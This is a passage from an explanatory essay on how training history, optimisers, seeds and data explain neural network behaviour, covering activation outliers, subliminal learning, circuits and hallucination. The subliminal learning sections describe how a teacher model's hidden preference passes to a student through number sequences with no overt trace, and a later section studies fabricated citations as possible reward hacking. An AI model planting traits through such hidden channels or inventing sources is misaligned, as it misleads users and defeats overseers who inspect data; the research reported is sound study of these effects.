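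So OrthoAdam removed the outliers only when the normalisation layer had a single scale. Giving each coordinate its own scale can also make the network treat coordinates differently. This is consistent with Elhage and colleagues' finding that removing those scales was not enough to remove the outliers when they trained with Adam. Apparently, either Adam or the separate scales can produce outliers without the other, much as either of two backup heads can complete a pattern. A researcher who changed only one of them would wrongly conclude that it made no difference.

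Softmax also contributes to outliers. Kaul and colleagues trained one model for longer with ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam and a single scale, and its kurtosis was 446 at the first token but only 20 at later ones. Switching to softmax-1 reduced these figures to 10 and 7. The extreme values at the first token seem to go with the attention sink, which softmax encourages, while Adam is largely responsible for those at later tokens. The explanation for a model's outliers therefore differs between the first token and later ones.

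Whether an explanation should mention the outliers, and so the optimiser, depends on the behaviour being explained. The outliers contribute little to ordinary prediction, since models without them do about as well. *S2D* (2026) accordingly treats their size as an avoidable artefact of Adam-type training, although it regards their directions as meaningful. A huge coordinate may therefore not represent a concept.

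The outliers matter much more when someone compresses a model by rounding its weights. Kaul and colleagues rounded the weights of two models with 1.4 billion parameters to 4 bits each. They compared the models' *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Before rounding, perplexity was nearly equal, at 13.4 for the standard model and 13.3 for a model with OrthoAdam and softmax-1. After rounding, it was 3,578 for the standard model and 13.6 for the other. The models differed in both optimiser and architecture, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

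### Other differences between optimisers

Optimisers can affect the sparsity of activations as well as outliers. Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting each weight separately. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that models trained with AdamW, a common version of Adam, had much sparser activations than models trained with Muon. The optimiser may have a smaller effect when it only adjusts a model that has already been trained. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) used Adam and Muon in this way and found that the kurtosis of activations was lower with Muon on four benchmarks, slightly lower with Adam on two and effectively tied on the other two.

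An optimiser can also affect how a network divides up its work, but the effect can depend on the objective. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) tested this on a task with several closely related parts, which were skips of different sizes around a cycle. With SGD, the network learned the skips gradually and found a representation they could share. With Muon, different heads seemed to learn different skips. With Adam, the network also seemed to miss the similarity between skips. But when the objective was cross-entropy instead of squared error, the network trained with SGD no longer seemed to find a shared representation either.

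The amount of pretraining data can reverse a comparison between optimizers. According to *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), models pretrained with Muon do better after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset) if pretraining used little data, but with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW do better. An accurate result from only one amount of data could therefore mislead readers who use a different amount.

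### Preferences hidden in numbers

The starting weights can matter in an even less obvious way. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called *subliminal learning*. In one experiment, they gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned them.

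Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed a similar procedure with Qwen, an open model with seven billion parameters. They told the teacher in a prompt that it loved a certain animal, and discarded outputs containing anything except numbers and separators. Each student trained on 10,000 examples, then answered 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" 100 times each. Without this training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it mentioned them in up to 50.4 per cent when Qwen's default instructions came before every training example and test question, and in up to 97.9 per cent when the instructions in both places identified the model as ChatGPT.

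In one control, students that train on numbers from a neutral teacher don't acquire the preference, so fine-tuning on numbers isn't enough by itself. Tang and colleagues report that Cloud and colleagues sharply reduced the effect by shuffling a teacher's numbers across its responses, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order. They also found no transfer between models that started from independent random weights. The dataset's content therefore couldn't explain the preference without reference to the model that learned from it.

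Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why a shared starting point helps. A toy model with two weights, u and v, which both start at 0, shows the idea. The model's preference for owls is u, and the number it outputs is u + v. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises u to 1, so the teacher now outputs 1.

The student starts from the same weights and is trained only to write the teacher's number, which is 1. Both weights, u and v, affect that number equally, so gradient descent raises each to ½. This also raises the student's preference for owls to ½. If a different student wrote v − u, training it to write 1 would raise v to ½ and lower u to −½, so its preference for owls would fall.

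More generally, let d be the teacher's change in weights and g the gradient of the number with respect to the weights. If the change is small, the teacher's number changes by about g·d. A student with the same starting weights takes a step proportional to (g·d)g, and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

(g·d)g · d = (g·d)²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher's change was itself a small gradient step towards liking owls, the student can't move away from liking owls either. A student with different starting weights has its own gradient h, and its overlap is (g·d)(h·d), which can be positive or negative. So the theorem explains why transfer is reliable with a shared start, but doesn't show that transfer is impossible without one.

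### What teacher and student have to share

"Starting weights" can mean either the random initial weights from which pretraining began or the pretrained base model from which fine-tuning begins. Two copies of one base model share their random initial weights, their pretraining text and the order of that text, so an experiment that compares "same model" with "different model" changes all of these at once.

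Tang and colleagues separated them using small language models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They counted how many students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming the animal among those students only.

| Models | What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|---|
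| Pythia | The same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia | Random starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia | Data order, but not random starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo | The same base model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo | Random starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
| OLMo | Training text, but not random starting weights | 48% | 3.4 points |
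| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 points |

Transfer also occurred between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. So none of these shared properties is necessary, but sharing the whole base model makes the effect much larger. In OLMo, models that shared only their random starting weights showed no more transfer than models that shared neither those weights nor the text. This is evidence against the idea that the random starting weights are the main cause, but it is consistent with the theorem, which applies to the weights at the start of fine-tuning.

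The medians leave out students that didn't beat the controls, so they overstate the typical effect. In Pythia, but not in OLMo, the strongest transfer between different models often required so much fine-tuning that the students got worse at predicting text.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share starting weights, because they need the same internal links between a preference and the numbers it affects. This is true only if training on similar data doesn't create those links. In OLMo, students that shared only their training text with the teacher did slightly better than those that shared only random starting weights, so training on similar data may create them.

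Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, examined the student's activations as well as its answers. They found that fine-tuning added a roughly constant vector to the activations, and that this vector closely matched the shift the animal prompt caused in the teacher. Adding the vector to a copy that had not been fine-tuned produced the preference. Undoing the change along that direction in the student removed more than half of the preference. They argue that transfer between models fails because different models represent the same concept with different vectors. Since transfer is often weak rather than absent, their explanation probably describes most of the effect but not all of it.

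Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's full probabilities for the next token, and students with a different base model from the teacher's did about as well as those with the same one. This is easier to explain than learning from numbers, because the teacher can give some probability to animal names even when the text contains none. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from one such test, in which a smaller Pythia model taught a larger one, almost no transfer remained.

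### Why a failed transfer is hard to interpret

Results also differ on which training methods the effect requires. Most of these experiments use *LoRA*, which keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition's *rank* limits how complicated it can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights directly, so they called transfer an artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues found that transfer failed with SGD and concluded that it needs an optimiser like Adam.

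Tang and colleagues then got transfer in a small Pythia model by training all its weights with plain SGD, at a much higher learning rate than Adam needs. This result refutes the general claims that LoRA and Adam are necessary, although both may well matter a great deal in the larger models the other groups used. A single failed experiment can't establish that something is necessary, because it shows only that the effect didn't appear under the settings tried.

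The result can also depend on which direction of transfer is tested. A small Pythia model passed its preference to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. A researcher who tested only transfer from the larger models to the small one might have concluded that these models can't influence each other.

Which random seeds a researcher varies also matters. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, the seed for generating the numbers affected the result much more than the seed for training the student. Training ten students on one set of numbers would therefore make the result look far more stable than it is, so a better test would use ten sets.

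Subliminal learning makes it difficult to explain a student's preference by its data alone. The data explain why the student differs from one that trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, but the base model explains why it differs from one that trained on the same numbers but has a different base model. Neither explanation would be obvious to someone who inspected the numbers for hidden references to animals.

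### Rules and shortcuts

Training text can also be compatible with more than one rule. To turn "The dog will run" into a question, a network could move the main verb's auxiliary, "will", to the front, or it could take a shortcut and move the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both methods give "Will the dog run?", but for "The dog that can bark will run", the shortcut produces the ungrammatical "Can the dog that bark will run?" The correct rule is *hierarchical* because it depends on the sentence's structure rather than its word order.

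If sentences like the second are rare in training, a network can do almost perfectly with either method, and its architecture doesn't determine which one it learns. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite experiments by Qin and colleagues that varied the syntactic complexity of the training data. Models learned either hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts depending on the data mixture, and a behaviour found in one model could be missing from another trained on slightly different data.

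The random seed can matter too, especially when the data barely favour one method over another. Biderman and colleagues describe studies in which random variation near such a threshold produced distinct clusters of networks that differed in their internal mechanisms and their behaviour on new kinds of input. One of these studies trained hundreds of small models and found that particular attention patterns were associated with particular behaviours outside the training data.

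An average can hide this. Suppose ten networks differ only in their seeds, and the researcher tests them on sentences where the two methods give different answers. Six learn the hierarchical rule and score 100 per cent, while four learn the shortcut and score 0. The average is 60 per cent, but no network scores near that. If a new mixture of data raises the average to 90, it may have led nine networks to learn the rule rather than made each network better at applying it.

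### Which parts of a circuit stay the same

Sometimes the seed affects only where in the network a mechanism forms, not the mechanism itself. Biderman and colleagues report a similar pattern from Tigges and colleagues (2024), who followed circuits through training and across models of different sizes. The high-level mechanisms stayed consistent, while the neurons involved changed considerably. Rivière and Trott later found that the attention heads most important for working out the meaning of ambiguous words were in different layers depending on the seed.

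Biderman and colleagues conclude that an explanation such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes the wrong level. That is right for an explanation of how models of this kind work, but an engineer who wants to edit one particular model needs to know the specific neuron. For her, the explanation is wrong only if she expects to find the same neuron in the next model.

The tools for finding mechanisms also use random seeds. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can learn different features if they start from different random weights. When features differ between two networks, researchers should therefore check how much they differ between two autoencoders trained on one network. Otherwise, they may attribute differences to the networks' training that the autoencoders introduced.

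### When the seed counts as noise

Researchers usually average over seeds to make a result more reliable. Biderman and colleagues point out that averaging also decides what the explanation is about, because it implicitly treats whatever is specific to a seed as "noise to be averaged over, not signal to be accounted for". They compare this with other choices in science, such as whether to treat temperature as a basic quantity or explain it by the movement of particles. They complain that AI researchers often make the choice without noticing.

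Ignoring differences between seeds is reasonable when the claim is about a training setup and the networks differ only in ways the claim doesn't mention. If ten networks trained from different seeds all complete patterns with an induction head, and only its position varies, "this setup produces induction heads" leaves out nothing important. Averaging the networks' scores is also reasonable if the scores vary only a little around one value and the mechanisms look alike. But researchers have to check both the scores and the mechanisms, because similar scores can come from different mechanisms.

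A reader can often tell from the individual runs when averaging went wrong. Scores in two separate groups are a bad sign, as is a spread between seeds as large as the reported difference. If a paper gives only averages, the reader can't rule out either problem. Another bad sign is when researchers average scores over ten seeds but look for a circuit in only one of the networks. Even if the average is accurate and the circuit exists, the circuit might explain the behaviour of only some of the ten networks.

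The order of the training data raises the same problem when researchers try to find which documents caused a behaviour. Biderman and colleagues distinguish what a document contributes when researchers shuffle the data and retrain from what it contributed to the actual run. The two can differ because documents that come late in training tend to have more influence. Suppose a document changes a model's answer only if it comes in the last tenth of the data. Removing it will change the answer in one shuffled run in ten, on average. But if it came in the last tenth of the actual run, this model's answer depends on it.

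The second version is the right one for explaining a model that people already use. Suppose a company trains ten networks, finds that six learn the hierarchical rule, and releases one of the other four. The company could truthfully report that the setup usually leads to the hierarchical rule, but to understand why the released model makes mistakes with long questions, users need to know that it learned the shortcut.

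## Deciding whether the training history belongs in the explanation

The company whose released network learned the shortcut has two ways to explain the network's mistakes on long questions. It can describe how the weights lead the network to move the first auxiliary, or how training produced those weights. If the first description is complete, the second may seem unnecessary.

### The argument that weights make history redundant

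The argument for leaving history out starts from the formula output = f(input; architecture, weights), which doesn't mention the training setup. Someone who has the architecture and the weights therefore gains nothing by learning about the training:

P(output | input, architecture, weights, history) = P(output | input, architecture, weights)

Philosophers say that a network's architecture and weights *screen off* its training history. Suppose two engineers have the network's weights and code, and one also has a complete log of the training run. The log doesn't help predict what the network will write after a given prompt, because both engineers can run the network and read off the probability of every token.

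This argument is sound, and it distinguishes the training setup from the architecture, which we need to compute f on every prompt. But the training history can still be a cause. If we see the ninth domino in a row fall, knowing who pushed the first won't improve our prediction about the tenth, even though that push caused it to fall.

The argument also applies only to questions about what this network will do. The weights can't explain why they have the values they do, and studying them reveals little about other networks. If four of a company's ten networks learned the shortcut, a reasonable guess is that an eleventh has about a 40 per cent chance of learning it. Someone who had studied the weights of only one network, however thoroughly, couldn't make that estimate.

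The training log is useful even for a single network, because nobody can run every relevant prompt before releasing a language model. If the log shows that a faulty script shuffled part of the training text, an engineer knows which prompts to try first. Training history can therefore be good evidence about what the weights do, although it would add nothing for someone who already knew what they do.

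### Triggering and structuring causes

*Explaining Behavior* (Fred Dretske, 1988) makes a useful distinction between triggering and structuring causes. When a room gets cold, a thermostat switches on the furnace. The fall in temperature is the *triggering cause* because it sets off the process. The electrician's work in connecting the thermostat to the furnace is the *structuring cause* because it explains why a fall in temperature switches on the furnace rather than, say, ringing a bell.

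In a network, the prompt is the triggering cause, while training and the designers' choice of architecture are structuring causes. The weights are like the wiring an electrician has installed, so an explanation that cites them describes the structure but not how it came about.

Invented citations show the difference. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve open models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. No correct citation exists for a third of the questions. Some of the models were base models, and others had gone through *post-training*, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

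One experiment kept each model's weights fixed and changed only whether the prompt asked for citations. Asking made post-trained models invent far more citations and the three base models invent fewer, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. Asking for citations also had a larger effect than asking for an answer of similar length, by 28.4 points in the corrected analysis and 12.6 in the one planned in advance.

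The request was the same for both groups, so it can't explain why they reacted differently. That difference calls for a structuring cause, and post-training is the obvious candidate. (A fourth base model, which Naboulsi added later, invented more citations when asked, so base models don't all react the same way.)

It is harder to say which part of post-training was responsible. Naboulsi hypothesised that training rewards answers that look well sourced, whether or not the sources exist. Consistent with this, a simple scoring model given only surface features of the citations scored the post-trained models' answers higher 86 per cent of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. But the models may just have learned to follow instructions, including instructions to give sources. Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate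 was strongest, but it didn't. As Naboulsi acknowledges, only an experiment that changes the reward during training could show that the reward is the cause.

Changing a network's input can hide a fault in the network itself. Biderman and colleagues give the example of DALL-E 2, an image generator that produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". OpenAI responded by secretly adding words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The added words explain why the pictures became more varied, but we have to look at how OpenAI trained the generator to explain why it produced mostly white men without them.

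### The case for studying development

Naomi Saphra coined the term "interpretability creationism" for the habit of studying only finished models. Her 2023 article of that title in The Gradient begins with the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries, Europeans thought that a nesting bird felt honoured by the egg and fed the chick out of Christian hospitality, even at the expense of her own young. This story fits everything an observer sees at the nest. People could see that the bird was being tricked only once they considered how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved.

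Researchers can make the same mistake about a network if they find a structure that looks useful and assume that the network depends on it. Some image classifiers have neurons that respond strongly to only one class of image, such as cats. Classifiers perform better if researchers prevent such neurons from developing, as Saphra explained in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), even though the neurons seem to help with recognising cats. Biderman and colleagues cite later work that found that these neurons are a remnant of early training.

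Saphra argues in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* that ablating parts of a finished network can mislead, because other parts may have adapted to a structure left over from training that no longer does anything useful. Suppose one head adds 5 to a coordinate of the residual stream and a later layer subtracts 5. Removing the head will damage the output, even though the network would work just as well with both steps removed. An ablation can also make a structure look unimportant when the network could never have reached its present state without it.

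Her main example is a group of attention heads in BERT that follow grammatical relations, such as the relation between a verb and its subject. Earlier researchers had found that removing these heads did more damage than removing others. Saphra and her colleagues looked for other kinds of evidence:

| What they did | What they found |
|---|---|
| Compared 25 finished models with different seeds | No significant correlation between how well attention followed grammar and how well the model did on a grammar test |
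| Watched models during training | Attention began to follow grammar abruptly at about 20,000 steps, and grammar scores jumped soon afterwards |
| Suppressed the pattern throughout training | Grammar scores stayed poor |
| Encouraged the pattern during training | Grammar scores jumped earlier |

The experiments that changed training are much better evidence than the first result, which on its own might have led someone to dismiss these heads. These experiments suggest that the models acquired their grammatical ability through this attention pattern. But more of the pattern isn't always better, since suppressing it briefly at the start of training improved the model. The experiments also don't show how much a finished model still relies on the pattern, which depends on its present weights.

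Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, generalise the argument. They would rather ask "why did the model develop this behavior?" than why it did X on input Y. They accept that the second question is useful, for example when a company has to account for its product, but consider it scientifically limited. An account of how training produces a behaviour can apply to every model trained the same way, not only to the one whose weights were studied. They complain that most research on circuits describes what a network computes but not why those computations developed.

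A single circuit in a single network is a weak basis for a general claim. Researchers can generalise by studying how circuits develop during training, but they can also look for the same circuit in many finished networks. If they find it, they can expect to find it in similar networks, even without knowing why it forms.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* proposes a mathematical theory of why training produces the weights it does, which is a theory of T in the formula weights = T(architecture, data, objective, optimiser, seed). It would start from the basic equations of training and predict how training proceeds, what representations form and what the final weights are like. The paper calls this "learning mechanics", and the stated hope is that it will be to mechanistic interpretability what physics is to biology.

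Even if this theory succeeds, researchers will still need to study individual networks. The theory is meant to predict averages and other coarse statistics, and it leaves out detail by design. For instance, it might predict how quickly induction heads form in networks of a certain size, but not which head in a particular network will become one.

### How a true history can fail to explain

Engineers trained every GPT-type model to predict the next token, but this explains very little about any one model, because it applies equally to a network that learned the hierarchical rule and one that learned the shortcut. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. A record of every change to the weights would distinguish the two networks, but we would need to understand what the weights do to tell which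 changes mattered.

A structure can also form for one reason and later do something else, or nothing. Induction heads form at about the time small models become much better at using earlier text. But Biderman and colleagues report later research in which models relied less on induction heads for a task once they had memorised it in their weights. Someone who knew only how the ability arose would wrongly attribute to the heads work that other parts of the model now do.

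We also can't conclude that a head produces a behaviour just because the two appeared at the same time in training. Trott and a colleague (*How a model got its weights*) studied how models tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The models began to do this about 1,000 steps into training. At about the same time, some heads in a small model began attending from "lamb" to the word before it. When they ablated the heads at each checkpoint, this did no harm before the ability appeared and reduced it afterwards, though less in larger models, where several heads did similar work. The ablations show that these heads contribute, and comparing checkpoints makes it less likely that the damage was just a side effect of removing something.

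Saphra accepts much of this. She says that causal claims require interventions, and that some claims, such as that a certain neuron responds to a certain property, need no training history. She proposes only that researchers repeat their analysis on several checkpoints. This takes little extra work when the checkpoints exist, but companies rarely share them, even with researchers who can see a model's internals.

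### One fault explained in two ways

Language models sometimes *hallucinate*, meaning they confidently state plausible falsehoods. This fault has one well-developed explanation based on training and another based on the finished network, which makes it a good case for comparing the two.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use training to explain why models make up facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that was missing from its training text. But a base model learns to imitate text in which people state birthdays, so it produces a date anyway.

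They prove a lower limit on such errors by comparing writing with a simpler task, which is to sort true statements from random false ones when half are of each kind. Leaving out some correction terms,

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

For facts without a pattern, they also prove a minimum error rate that depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, because the share of facts seen only once indicates how many more the model has never seen. With 100 million training examples and a well-calibrated model, the correction terms lower this minimum only to about 18 per cent.

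This proof doesn't depend on the transformer or any other architecture, but Kalai and colleagues also describe errors that the architecture causes. A trigram model, an old design, chooses each word based only on the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

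They argue that hallucinations survive post-training because of how benchmarks grade answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores nothing. They propose penalising wrong answers and telling models the penalty. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so declining is better.

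Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internals of a finished model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied with an apology that it couldn't find a record of him. They traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and topics suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

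The fault appeared when Lindsey and colleagues asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some features for familiar names were weakly active, and they suppressed "can't answer" although the model had no correct answer. When the researchers inhibited these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Activating them in the Batkin prompt made it name a sport, apparently at random.

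These interventions support the explanation but don't show that it is complete. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by large amounts to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. They also say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a related pattern in ten other models. They compared the score of the best token for starting an answer with that of the best token for declining. The parts of the models that favoured answering acted in earlier layers, while those that favoured declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. On average, the models still leaned towards answering 27 per cent of the questions that had no answer.

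### Whether the two explanations compete

| | Training and grading | Features in the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why do language models guess instead of declining? | Why does this model guess about Karpathy but not about Batkin? |
| Prediction | Base models make more errors when more facts appear only once in their data, and grading without penalties encourages guessing | The model is most likely to invent an answer when the name is familiar but the fact is not |
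| Remedy | Penalise wrong answers more than "I don't know" | Weaken the features that suppress "can't answer", or use internal activations to decide when to decline |
| Evidence against it | Guessing stays as common in models trained under the new grading | Inhibiting the features leaves the invented answers unchanged |

The explanations mostly answer different questions, so they don't compete. Lindsey and colleagues themselves trace hallucination to pretraining, which encourages plausible guesses, and say that later training taught the model to decline to answer. Nguyen and colleagues also start by observing that training and evaluation reward guessing.

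Neither explanation can answer the other's question. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their coauthors, it declined. His papers are probably rarer in the training data than Karpathy's, so someone who knew only that rare facts cause errors might have expected a false answer about Batson and a true one about Karpathy. The limit that Kalai and colleagues describe applies to base models, so this result doesn't refute it, but it does show that we need the features to explain these two answers. But the features can't explain why models from so many companies guess.

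The remedies also suit different people. A company that has already released a model can act on its internal activations without retraining it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activations of the parts they had identified, and used it to decide when a model should answer. Its decisions were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own preference, and it declined answerable questions 2.5 times less often. But a classifier doesn't change what training rewards, so the company's next model may have the same fault. Changing the grading could prevent that, if grading is responsible.

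It is still uncertain whether right-or-wrong grading causes models to hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing gets the best score under such grading, but they don't show that it made any particular model guess. Naboulsi found that post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8 to 56.7 per cent, but couldn't isolate the effect of the reward. Post-training can also reduce hallucination. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the start of a sentence about Batkin's sport, without the usual conversation format, it wrote "Pickleball". In a conversation, where post-training had taught it to be more careful, it declined to answer. "Post-training" is therefore too broad a category to be called either the cause of hallucination or the cure.

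Studying the finished network can also help answer questions about its training history. *H-Neurons* (2025) identified neurons whose activity predicts when an assistant model will hallucinate. It found that the same neurons made similar predictions in the base model and that post-training had changed their weights very little, which suggests that they became linked to hallucination during pretraining. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirmed that such neurons predict hallucination and that suppressing them as a group affects accuracy, but found no evidence that these particular neurons are uniquely responsible. They seem to be a sample from a larger group that carries similar information. The claim about pretraining may well still hold if it is made about the larger group.

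Ferrando and colleagues, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), reached a similar conclusion about refusals. Using sparse autoencoders trained on a base model, they found directions that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Changing the assistant model's activations along these directions could make it decline questions about familiar names or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. They suggest that post-training repurposed a mechanism the base model already had, which the order of the training stages alone could not have shown.

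### Predicting from the training task

An explanation from training can be useful before anyone has looked inside a network. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues used the task of predicting the next word of internet text to predict that models would do better on problems whose answers are likely pieces of text, even when a problem has exactly one right answer and likelihood is irrelevant. They expected the likelihood of the question to matter too, but less.

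One such problem is decoding a message in which every letter has been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Suppose that a model's decoding favours the right message over a wrong one by 10 to 1, and that the model also takes into account how likely each message is as an English sentence. If the two are equally likely, it should choose the right one with a probability of 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If the right message is 20 times less likely, the odds become 10 to 20, and the probability falls to 33 per cent. The probability falls because the model treats the right message as a less likely sentence, not because the cipher is harder.

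*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested whether this still happened in o1, an early OpenAI model with extra training to reason before answering. On shift ciphers, o1 decoded 92 per cent of messages correctly when the answers were most likely as text, and 47 per cent when they were least likely. It also tended to use more tokens on the less likely answers. The extra training apparently hadn't removed this effect of next-word prediction. But o1 is two years old, and newer models may have much less trouble with these ciphers.

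This is a success for explaining a model by its training task, because the prediction came first and didn't require anyone to examine the weights. In cases like this, the training history also helps people who can't test every prompt. But the pattern doesn't prove that next-word prediction is the cause. Any system that combines uncertain evidence with expectations about language might make more mistakes on unlikely sentences, whatever its training objective. To rule this out, researchers would have to train similar models on a different objective. Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't show how o1 decodes a cipher or at which step a likely word replaces the right one.

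### What a part is for

Interpretability researchers often say what a part of a network is *for*, as well as what it does. Philosophers disagree about whether such a claim is about the past. On historical theories, such as Ruth Millikan's, a part's function is the effect for which evolution or a similar process selected it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so only pumping is the heart's function. On causal-role theories, such as Robert Cummins's from 1975, a part's function is what it contributes to some present ability of the whole system. Defenders of this view can point out that two centuries before Darwin, William Harvey worked out that the heart pumps blood around the body.

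Historical theories can apply to networks because training resembles selection, in that it strengthens weights whose effects reduce the loss. Dretske similarly thought that, through learning, an internal state that indicates some condition can come to control behaviour *because* it indicates that condition. If Ferrando and colleagues are right, something like this happened to the features for familiar names, which already indicated that a name was familiar before post-training made them control whether the model answers.

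The theories describe the Karpathy case differently. On a historical theory, we might say that the features' function is to allow an answer when the model can give a correct one, since post-training presumably rewarded that. The features would then have malfunctioned. On a causal-role theory, they suppressed "can't answer" in response to a familiar name, as they always do, so nothing inside the network malfunctioned even though the answer was wrong.

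Historical theories are attractive mainly because they can explain malfunction. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, which is hard to say if a part's function is only what it does now. But we can't always determine a part's function from its history. In training, familiar names and available answers usually went together, so post-training may have strengthened the features because they responded to one or because they responded to the other. Philosophers have long had the same trouble with frogs, which snap at any small, dark, moving thing. Evolution may have selected this response because it caught flies or because it caught small, dark, moving things, which were mostly the same in the frogs' environment.

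Historical theories also have the odd consequence that the parts of one network can have functions while the same parts of an identical network have none. Suppose a random number generator produced the exact weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two networks would give the same probabilities for every prompt, and every ablation would have the same effect on both. On Millikan's theory, the parts of the randomly generated network would have no functions, because nothing selected them. Yet the same circuit would correctly describe both networks.

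The present causal roles of a network's parts are therefore enough to explain how it produces its outputs. They are also all that ablating or patching the finished network can measure. Calling a structure vestigial means that it contributed to some ability at an earlier checkpoint and no longer does. This compares the structure's causal roles at two times, so it doesn't require a historical theory of functions.

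A researcher needs evidence about a network's training to claim that the network has a part because of what that part does. If removing an attention head stops the network from copying names, she can say that the head contributes to copying. To say that training built or kept the head because it copies names, she would have to change the training, for example by removing repeated names from the text, and see whether the head still forms.
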